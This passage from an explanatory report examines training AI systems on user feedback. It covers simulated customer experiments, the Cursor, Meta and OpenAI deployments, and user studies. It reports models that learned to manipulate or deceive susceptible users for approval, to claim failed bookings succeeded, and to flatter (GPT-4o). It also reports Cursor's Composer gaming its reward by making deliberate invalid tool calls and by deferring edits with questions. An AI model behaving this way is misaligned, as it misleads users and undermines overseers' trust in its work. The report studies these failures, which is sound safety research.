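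The cause of this decline is unknown. At least 90% of the lessons were correct, so bad lessons do not explain it. The agent may have had too few lessons. It got only about two a day, compared with more than 20 when learning from the true outcome, because the judge accepted only about one in eight of its good attempts. But some earlier agents had even fewer lessons and kept their gains for two weeks. Limiting an agent that learns from the true outcome to two lessons a day would help to show whether too few lessons caused the decline.

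A larger judge might not solve the problem of politeness. The 32-billion-parameter model that labelled the training data misclassified about half of the politely unhappy reactions as approval, even though it had generated them.

### Grateful customers with failed requests

The WebShop user always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp removed this advantage by using τ²-bench, a test in which the agent serves airline, retail and telecom customers by following a company's policies and changing its database. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the customers and saw only the conversation. Real customers often see only the conversation too, which the theory section gave as a reason feedback can reward failure.

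The two-question judge interpreted these customers' responses correctly, but in 80% of the conversations it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had sincerely thanked it. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent did not complete the task, but the customer said everything was perfect, and the judge accepted the conversation with 99% confidence.

The table shows the share of exam tasks that the 1.7-billion-parameter agents completed on the first day and after 30 days. Each figure is an average of three lives. The agents never practised telecom tasks.

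| Exam | Learning from the true outcome (%) | Learning from customers' reactions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 28 → 35 | 25 → 2 |
| Retail | 11 → 6 | 11 → 3 |
| Telecom | 32 → 10 | 33 → 8 |

The airline results show the clearest harm from learning from reactions. Scores on the whole exam fell from 23% to 13% for agents that learned from the true outcome, and from 23% to 4% for those that learned from reactions. With three lives in each group, the gap between the final scores could be due to chance. The experiment also had no comparison group of agents that never learned.

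Learning from correct lessons did not stop the agents from losing other skills. About three quarters of the lessons from the true outcome came from airline tasks, where the small models succeeded most often. Learning only from successes gives an agent the least practice at its weakest tasks, which probably narrowed what these agents could do.

### How much one bad lesson matters

Kongsilp pooled the 97 two-week WebShop lives in which the agent learned at least once. Lives in which failed attempts made up a larger share of the agent's lessons tended to end with lower scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that one ranking exactly reversed the other. Without the lives in which the agent learned from the true outcome, it was −0.61.

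This does not prove that bad lessons cause the decline. An agent that has already collapsed can produce only failures, so its poor performance also raises the share of bad lessons. Agents that were not judged by the true outcome could also retry failed tasks and trained on the corrected attempts, so the groups differed in more than their judges.

The first night gives better evidence, because the agents all started at about the same level. Of the 20 WebShop agents with a separate judge, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of the seven ended with a score of 3 or less. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it never learned anything. Early lessons probably matter so much because there are few others to outweigh them.

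Nightly training may have made these errors worse, but the study does not show that, because Kongsilp did not also train an agent once on a stored collection of the same reactions. Kongsilp suggests comparing the nightly loop with offline training in future. Kongsilp also suggests learning from what customers do, since they don't return items or repeat requests to be polite. Some of these signals would arrive much later than a thank-you.

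### Learning to win approval

Training on user feedback can teach a model to seek approval that it hasn't earned. Williams, Carroll and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model with safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who in effect gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The team trained it on these ratings with KTO and used the new version in the next round. Another copy of Llama simulated the ratings in three of the four settings, and GPT-4o-mini did so in the fourth.

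| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for something harmful that the user wanted to do | Encourage it |
| Booking travel | No mention of an error that the user could not see | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice about a risky choice | A pleasant experience after choosing the harmful option | Leave out the risks |
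| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such responses. This is unrealistic for the therapy conversations, since many people would value honest advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated that experiment with two kinds of users. Most were independent and disliked harmful encouragement. A minority, who were easily led or overly dependent on the chatbot, rewarded such encouragement. Even when this minority made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and gave harmful encouragement only to them, treating everyone else appropriately. It could do this even when that information did not describe them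 as gullible.

Both properties that this report compares contributed to the result. Training on fresh responses let behaviour that was rare at the start become common. Theorists hope the same process will make good but rare responses common. A stored set of reactions to the original model would probably have contained few harmful responses to reward. Learning from users also let the model target individuals. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. A user's own messages, however, show what kind of person is giving the rating.

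One of the two remedies the team tried was to mix standard safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, which made the model look safer than it was. Those tests were poor at detecting the problem anyway. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original.

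The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. Four versions of this filter often reduced the damage, but none worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to discourage users from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This was harder for the filter to identify as harmful. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model still learned the harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

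When Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to reason before it answered, it nearly always justified a harmful response as being for the user's own good, even though its training had not involved such reasoning. A developer therefore probably could not rely on a model's stated reasons to catch the problem, although the researchers caution that these reasons may not reflect how the model reached its response.

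The experiment shows that such manipulation can arise, but it doesn't measure how often it would with real users. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated susceptible users to reward harm, and they describe the setting with risky choices as unrealistic. They argue that the result matters as long as a small fraction of real people sometimes give feedback like this. In support, they cite Wen and colleagues, who found that RLHF can lead models to mislead annotators about factual and coding questions. A milder form of the problem has reached the public in the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, covered in the next section.

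Later research suggests that susceptible users may not be a fixed minority. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that susceptibility depends on how a response is framed, with appeals to authority and emotion having the strongest effects. Some effects were still present a week later. Someone who usually resists flattery might therefore be swayed by a confident claim of expertise or an urgent tone, and a model that learns from ratings could find moments when almost any user is susceptible.

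Hostile users are a separate danger. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback can corrupt a model that all users share.

### What simulated users leave out

How far to trust these simulations depends on how closely the simulated users resemble people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, by comparing 451 people who played customers in 165 tasks with 31 language models in the same role. The people and the models all talked to the same agent.

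For each kind of behaviour, the researchers compared how much of it people showed (H) with how much the model showed (M):

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, if people expressed frustration in 20% of conversations and a simulator did so in 5%, the similarity would be 40. An overall index averages four groups of such behaviours with two other measures, which are how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator matched those with people and how closely the simulator's ratings matched people's. The best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when the researchers compared them with one another.

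The simulators were too cooperative and too similar to one another. They gave all the details of their request at once, and when the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course without objecting. This made the tasks easier, so agents succeeded more often than they did with people. Simulators also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were higher than people's by 18% of the scale. More capable models were not reliably better simulators, and four models trained to imitate people did worse than most of the general ones in the main comparison.

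Given these findings, some of the gratitude for failed tasks in Kongsilp's customer-service experiment may have come from Gemini's tendency to be polite, so real customers might have produced fewer bad lessons. But real customers could not have seen the database either, so they would still have missed many failures. OpenClaw-RL's simulated users probably made learning look too easy, because they asked for a correction whenever a response fell short. Many real people would have fixed the formatting themselves or put up with it.

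In WebShop, Kongsilp chose how often users were polite about failure. When the agent bought nothing, the user had a base 50% chance of giving up politely, a 30% chance of repeating the request and a 20% chance of staying silent. An untrained agent that buys nothing on about 24 of its 30 daily tasks would therefore receive around a dozen polite goodbyes on the first day, and the judge had to misread only one to put the agent at risk. The experiment shows how a collapse can happen, but its frequency depends on these choices, and fewer lives might have collapsed with blunter users.

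Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with real users recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, simulated users made the agent look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. They represented speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least accurately, so an agent that learned only from simulated users might adapt least well to these groups.

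*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) cites research showing that simulated users have more knowledge and less varied thinking than the people they imitate. A simulated beginner may therefore correct an error that a real beginner would believe, which would make user corrections look more reliable than they are.

The simulated users in these experiments also had no lasting relationship with the agent. None of them stopped using it for good, found out weeks later that a booking had failed, or learned to give clearer instructions, as the CerealBar players did. No user's preferences shifted under the agent's influence over many conversations, although the theory of influenceable preferences suggests that this could be among the most serious effects of learning from users.

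## Company reports on systems trained by their users

A company with millions of users can train a model on their reactions instead of simulating them. It can then give the new version to a random group of users and see whether they respond better than those who still have the old one. Cursor, Meta and OpenAI have published accounts of training models on their users' reactions. Each company was describing its own product, and none has released the data outsiders would need to check its figures.

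Only Cursor's systems learn live, meaning that users' reactions change the model within hours and users then react to the changed model. Meta and OpenAI trained in batches on reactions they had already collected.

| System | What users do | How soon it affects the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accept or ignore a code suggestion | 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Cursor Composer | Keep, change or complain about an agent's work | About 5 hours |
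| Meta AI chatbot | Add a heart to a response | In the next large training run |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | In the next model update |

### When to show a code suggestion

Cursor's Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next. It runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes nobody could guess what the programmer wants, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

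One solution is a separate filter that predicts whether the user will accept a suggestion. Jain cites an outside analysis from 2022 that found such a filter in GitHub's Copilot. The filter used 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to stop producing unwelcome suggestions, so that the decision could use everything the model had learned about code.

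In Jain's simplified version, the reward is 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If p is the probability that the user will accept, showing the suggestion is worth, on average:

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of +0.15, so the model should show it. One with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so the model should show nothing. These rewards set the threshold at 25%, and Cursor could lower it to 15% by changing the rewards to 0.85 for an accepted suggestion and −0.15 for a rejected one. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions the model could make elsewhere in the code.

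The model is not given the value of p. Cursor uses a policy gradient, which, like the updates to the CerealBar agent, makes each action more or less probable according to its reward. Suppose the model shows 100 suggestions in similar situations and users accept ten of them. The total reward is 10 × 0.75 − 90 × 0.25 = −15, so training makes such suggestions rarer and silence more common. Silence has a reward of 0, so in this simplified version it contributes nothing to the update. Unless the model still makes an occasional suggestion in such situations, training therefore provides no evidence that users would now welcome one.

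The policy gradient is exact only when the suggestions come from the current version of the model. Cursor therefore gives users the new checkpoint after each update and collects their reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The controlled comparisons of online and offline training suggest that slightly older data might work nearly as well, but Jain does not report any test of a slower cycle.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures refer to the same amount of coding, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of the new model's 79 and reject about 49 instead of 70.

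Users benefit from fewer interruptions, but the suggestions themselves may not have improved. If a filter removed 21 of every 100 suggestions, and users would have rejected all 21, the acceptance rate would rise by 27% with the other 79 unchanged. No filter is that accurate, but one like Copilot's might have achieved part of the gain. Jain does not compare the new model with a filter, or with a model trained once on a stored collection of the same reactions.

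The result also depends on what counts as a rejection, since most people ignore a bad suggestion and keep typing. RLinf, a reinforcement learning framework, offers an open re-creation of Cursor's method. According to RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, this version records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. If a programmer read a long suggestion for 12 seconds before accepting it, the model would therefore be trained as if they had rejected it.

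### A new version of Composer every five hours

Composer is Cursor's coding agent. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding sessions, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer. They therefore continue the training on real sessions, in a repeating cycle:

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current checkpoint, collecting billions of tokens.
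2. The company converts these responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new checkpoint, and the cycle starts again.

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes CursorBench, a test whose tasks come from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. The requests are short, with a median of 390 characters, but the median solution changes 181 lines of code. Cursor also tests how an agent handles interruptions and whether it edits code when the user only asked a question.

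Jackson and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the data on-policy, that is, using only reactions to the current version of the model. The rewards are so noisy that training needs large batches to make any progress, and reactions to older versions would make progress harder still. Older data would also make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions. The test covered people using Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

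| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Time users wait for a response | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, confidence intervals or starting levels. If the first figure is a relative change and 80% of edits stayed in the code before, 81.8% would stay afterwards. The test also didn't include a version trained offline on the same reactions, so it supports the claim that training on users' reactions improved Composer, but not that training every five hours was better than training once. The faster responses also make the result harder to interpret, because a quicker agent may annoy people less even if its code is no better.

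*Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes two similar measures that Cursor uses to test the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The first is the share of the agent's code that remains in the project after fixed periods. For the second, a language model reads the user's next message to judge whether the agent succeeded. If the user moves on to another feature, the agent probably did its job, but a pasted error report is a sign that it failed.

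Checking whether users keep code is better than counting how often they accept it, because faults have time to appear. It is also closer to measuring the consequences that Silver and Sutton want systems to learn from. But people keep code they have never checked, and they throw away prototypes that did exactly what they wanted. An agent can also raise its score by attempting only easy edits.

Live learning is a small part of Composer's training. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, calls it "pretty inefficient". In a simulation, the agent can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times. If four of 16 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below. A real user's request gets only one attempt, so when it fails, Cursor can't easily tell whether the agent did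 badly or the task was nearly impossible.

The agent also has to be good before live learning can begin. Cassano notes that people won't use a bad model, so it would receive no feedback. Failures during use also waste people's time, whereas a failed simulation wastes only computing power. Dmytro Dzhulgakov, whose company Fireworks supplied infrastructure for the training, describes live learning as a finishing touch.

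The technical report for Composer 2 supports this description. The model scored 61.3 on CursorBench, compared with 44.2 for Composer 1.5, and the report attributes the improvement to further training on code and reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. This score is not comparable with the changes in the A/B test, but it suggests that most of the agent's ability comes from sources other than learning from users. Cursor sells these models and has an incentive to make its methods sound impressive, so Cassano's remarks about inefficiency are more credible than the company's success figures.

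### Two loopholes in Composer's reward

Jackson and colleagues also describe two cases of reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn it a negative reward.

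A simple version of the reward shows why this worked. Success is worth +1, failure −1 and a discarded example 0. If the agent succeeds with probability p, an honest attempt is worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. When p is below 50%, that is negative, so a discarded example is worth more.

| Chance of success | Honest attempt | Broken call, if discarded | Broken call, if counted as a failure |
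|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 30% | −0.4 | 0 | −1 |
| 10% | −0.8 | 0 | −1 |

Broken calls can become more common even if training doesn't reward them, because training makes honest attempts at hard tasks less probable and so makes everything else the agent might do more probable. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In this simple version, an honest attempt is then the better choice if it has any chance of success.

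Tab's reward has the same structure, since showing no suggestion also earns 0. Cursor wanted Tab to hold back when it would probably be wrong, but Composer could avoid being judged only because of an accident in how the company processed its data.

The second loophole was harder to close. Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes, so it could not lose reward for code it never wrote. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor couldn't just penalise questions, because a good agent should ask one when a request is ambiguous. But nothing in the reward stopped the trend, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply without a correction. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function, though Jackson and colleagues do not describe the change.

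They argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live learning because the model can exploit every step, from collecting data to calculating rewards, but that it is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users notice when they don't get what they need, so each attempted hack helps expose a bug.

The two examples give this argument only limited support. In the first, users were presumably unhappy with broken tool calls, but Cursor was discarding the examples that would have recorded this. In the second, the company found the problem by monitoring how often the agent edited code. Jackson and colleagues also say that raising a reward that truly captures what users want must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but the reward in both of their examples did not capture what users wanted.

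Simulated training has loopholes too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes exercises in which the agent had to rebuild a feature deleted from a project. In one case, the agent worked out part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. Such tricks may be easier to spot in a simulation, where developers can inspect everything and no user is waiting for the result.

### When feedback comes hours later

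Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks and return to the user only every few hours. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would be judging a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

Rarer feedback slows the cycle. If feedback arrived a tenth as often, a batch that now takes four hours to collect would take 40. Cassano says Cursor has been trying to shorten its update interval but will eventually have to lengthen it again as feedback becomes rarer. Live learning could therefore become less immediate as agents become more capable.

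A single rating for hours of work is also harder to learn from. The agent may have made hundreds of tool calls, and a thumbs-down at the end doesn't show which one was bad. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a method that resembles the hints in OpenClaw-RL. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, receives an error message and still finishes the task, the final reward will hardly reflect the mistake. Cursor therefore uses a reminder of the available tools as the hint, and applies it only to the step with the bad call.

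The announcement does not mention live learning or say that these hints come from users. A user's complaint could serve as such a hint if it identified the step that went wrong. But after a system has worked unsupervised for several hours, many users will know only that the result is wrong.

Cursor, the company best known for live learning, also uses its users' behaviour for batch training on stored data. It says it trained the Grok 4.5 model jointly with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including users' interactions with code and software tools. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and has since renamed Cursor's editor Grok Build, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

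### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can hold a finger on a response and add a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama 3 to earn more of these hearts, a method they call RLUF. They used it because annotators follow a company's guidelines and may not share the priorities of everyday users.

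Only about 0.1% of responses receive a heart. Han and colleagues chose this signal because its meaning is clear, the total number is still large, and people who give hearts are more likely to come back. When the share of responses that new users gave a heart on their first day was 10 percentage points higher, their odds of still using the chatbot in their second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. People who already like the chatbot may both give hearts and return, so this doesn't show that earning hearts brings people back. Meta also benefits from frequent use whether or not it helps the user.

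The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a response would receive a heart. The model scored a response that had received a heart above one that had not about 85% of the time. Its average score on 10,000 prompts also correlated closely (0.95) with how the number of hearts had changed across ten earlier versions of the chatbot.

A heart rates a single response, whereas ordinary preference data compares two responses to the same request. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues kept only one response from each pair in a public dataset of annotators' comparisons, labelled as accepted or rejected. A reward model trained on these single labels was only about 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on the full pairs. Feedback on single responses can therefore be nearly as useful as comparisons, at least when it comes from careful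 annotators.

The heart model was poor at telling factual responses from false ones and, like WildReward before its correction, sometimes scored justified refusals too low. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues combined the heart model with two conventional reward models trained on annotators' judgments of helpfulness and safety.

They trained three versions of the chatbot and randomly assigned users to them. The versions differed only in the weight of the heart model. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. In the table, the helpfulness score comes from the helpfulness reward model, and safety violations are failures on a set of safety test prompts.

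| Weight of hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations (%) | Responses containing "bye" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7 | 2.8 |

Han and colleagues report the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages of Bradley-Terry scores mean little. If the average gap between the scores applied to every prompt, annotators would prefer the original version's response to the second version's about 52% of the time, and to the third's about 56%. Both new versions were slightly less safe than the original, but the one with the larger weight was no less safe than the other. The researchers' summary that hearts increased "while maintaining helpfulness and safety" is therefore generous.

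Most visibly, responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, although their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The version with the largest weight also began to end conversations for no reason. Users often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The chatbot learned to add farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

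These farewells probably explain little of the increase in hearts. If including "bye" doubles a message's chance of getting a heart, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the total number of hearts. Most of the 28% increase must have another cause, most likely the warmer tone. Han and colleagues suggest that future training could reward hearts only when a response is also helpful, so that a misplaced farewell earns no reward.

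Meta kept the rest of the training the same, so its experiment isolates the effect of adding a user signal better than Cursor's does. But Meta measured success by the same reaction it trained the model to get, and Han and colleagues do not report whether people who used the new versions got better answers or came back more often. The experiment also cannot show whether using feedback sooner matters, because the hearts were for responses from earlier chatbots and the heart model stayed the same throughout training.

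### What a million prompts can detect

Each version of Meta's chatbot answered at least a million prompts in the test. If 0.1% of responses receive a heart, a million prompts produce only about 1,000 hearts. Chance alone makes a count of this size vary by about 32, the square root of 1,000. The difference between two such counts typically varies by about 45.

A difference has to be about twice that, or about 90 hearts (a rise of about 9%), to be statistically significant. Meta's test could easily miss a real improvement of that size. The improvement would have to be about 13% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

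The second version received about 97 extra hearts, just above the limit. Meta's 95% confidence interval for this 9.7% rise runs from 0.7% to 19%, so the true effect could be almost nothing. For the third version's 28% rise, the interval is 19% to 37%. Both calculations treat every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned users to versions, and one enthusiastic user can give many hearts. If this increased the variance by about 17%, the second version's rise would no longer be significant. The third version's rise would remain significant unless the variance was about nine times as large.

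An experiment of this size is even less useful for finding rare harms. If a chatbot encouraged a dangerous decision in one of every 100,000 responses, a million prompts would produce about ten cases, and the test would probably miss a doubling of that rate. Someone would also have to recognise each case, since the user might have thanked the chatbot for its support.

Companies can estimate user satisfaction more precisely from sparse ratings by predicting the missing ones. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) reports a test of this method with more than 15,000 users of the coding agent OpenHands. The researchers trained a model to predict how satisfied users were, then combined its predictions with the ratings users had actually given. This made the confidence intervals 40% narrower than in an ordinary A/B test. Getting the same precision by collecting more ratings would take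 nearly three times as much data. However, the method only makes the estimate of satisfaction more precise, and users may be satisfied with bad advice.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

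OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The relative weight of each reward shapes how the model behaves. This update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed the model's use of memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

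This can happen without any change to the primary reward. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.6 on the primary reward and 0.5 on the thumbs reward, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward makes up 10% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.59 to 0.54. If it makes up 30%, the flattering answer wins by 0.62 to 0.57.

OpenAI calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment and says that each change "may have played a part". User feedback can favour agreeable responses, so OpenAI thinks the new reward probably made the problem worse. It also saw cases in which memory increased sycophancy, but had no evidence of a broad effect. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI gave a simpler explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

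Neither account reports an experiment in which OpenAI trained the same model without the thumbs reward, so the episode does not prove that users' ratings caused the sycophancy. It does fit the simulations by Williams and colleagues, in which models learned to manipulate users for approval. Blaming several changes also suits OpenAI, because it makes the failure look like an unlucky combination.

It is clearer that the tests failed. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no test for it. OpenAI released the model because users liked it, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The admission is easier to believe because it is embarrassing for the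 company.

The A/B test was a poor check because it relied partly on the same signal as the training. OpenAI's tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between responses, and how much people use the product. If people reward flattery, a flattering model will score well in both training and testing. Meta's experiment has the same weakness because it used hearts for both.

OpenAI finished releasing the update to all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and other signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI doesn't say what this feedback was, but written complaints can describe a fault that a thumbs-up doesn't reveal.

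Afterwards, OpenAI promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, take hands-on testing more seriously and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It planned to keep using user feedback, but to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also planned to let users influence their own conversations with real-time feedback, which could keep one person's preference for praise from changing the model for everyone else.

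Careful hands-on testing is hard to combine with live learning. OpenAI took about two days after the full release to conclude that GPT-4o had a problem. At Cursor's fastest pace, a company would release about nine more checkpoints in that time, each trained on reactions to the one before. Programmers have some protection because code that doesn't run gives them a reason to complain, which flattery doesn't. But a gradual change, such as Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid edits, might not stand out in any single checkpoint. Developers would then have to work out when the change began before choosing which version to restore.

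## User studies: who gives feedback and whether it tracks what helps them

OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o partly because the users who tried it seemed to like it. That reasoning assumes that people who react are similar to those who don't, and that people like what helps them. User studies give reason to doubt both assumptions, although many are small or use artificial situations.

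### Who rates and who stays silent

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, argue that ratings come mostly from users who were delighted or, far more often, disappointed. If so, the few users who rate responses are not a random sample, and their ratings can be biased as well as imprecise. The paper mentions a deployed system that scored 34% for quality based on its users' ratings and 83% after correction. The example comes from an earlier publication of their method, and the 83% appears to be that method's estimate, not an independent measurement.

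A gap of this size is easy to produce. Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot, which receives 83 thumbs-up and 162 thumbs-down, so 34% of its ratings are positive. Two very different chatbots could get these ratings:

| | Mostly good chatbot | Mostly poor chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 8,300 | 3,400 |
| Share of them who rate | 1% | 2.45% |
| Dissatisfied users | 1,700 | 6,600 |
| Share of them who rate | 9.5% | 2.45% |
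| Ratings | 83 up, 162 down | 83 up, 162 down |

Collecting more ratings in the same way would not show which chatbot it is. The developer also needs to know how often satisfied and dissatisfied users each leave ratings, which it could estimate by surveying a random sample of users.

Morandi and Viswanathan at Cisco propose a statistical correction that groups conversations by topic and weights each topic by its share of all conversations, not just the rated ones. They tested it by simulating biased ratings for a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored the responses. With rough prior information about response rates, the corrected estimates were wrong by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 25 to 43 for a simple average of the ratings. Without that information, they were still wrong by 22 to 33 points. Because the researchers chose how biased the simulated users were, the test does not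 show how biased real users are.

Reweighting feedback can correct an average, but training a model also requires examples of what users who gave no feedback wanted, and statistical corrections can't supply them.

The mix of ratings may also change as a system improves. In *Who's in Charge?*, an analysis of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) suggest that better models may attract fewer complaints about basic failures. Conversations in which people rely too heavily on the chatbot could then make up a growing share of rated conversations without becoming more common overall.

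### Why people retry instead of explaining

Writing a correction takes more effort than giving a rating. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chatbot gets something wrong. The 11 experienced users, from technology companies and universities, often repeated or rephrased the request. If that failed, they started a new conversation, tried another chatbot or did the work themselves. Some knew what they wanted but could not put it into words.

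The other five, who included schoolteachers and retired people, had little experience using chatbots for complex tasks. They were especially likely to give up, because they did not know that they could correct the chatbot. Five people are too few to show how common this is. But if it is widespread, a system that learns from written corrections will learn mainly from experienced users.

The researchers then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface with feedback tools that let users comment on particular passages, compare versions side by side, and open a separate panel with clarifying questions from the model. Twenty volunteers wrote one text with FeedbackGPT and another with ChatGPT, spending at least 20 minutes on each. The researchers classified every message that commented on a response or asked for a change.

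| Feedback messages | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to the goal of the task | 32% | 58% |
| Said specifically what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Were clearly worded | 78% | 85% |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

The difference in clarity could be due to chance. The interface may have caused some of the extra length, because it let users insert ready-made instructions with one tap.

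More specific feedback did not make people noticeably happier with the result. On a five-point scale, they rated the finished text at 3.91 with FeedbackGPT and 3.87 with ChatGPT, and their own productivity at 3.65 and 3.63. Nine of the 20 said the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them. All 20 had used chatbots before, so the study does not show whether these tools would help the people who gave up in the interviews. The researchers suggest using the more specific feedback for training but did not test this.

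### How the design of a feedback tool affects the data

Even people who want to give feedback may not find the right tool for it. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a collaboration between academic researchers and eBay. Of the 40 popular products they inspected, eight had no feedback tool for their generative AI features. Then 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, each assessed the feedback tools of three products.

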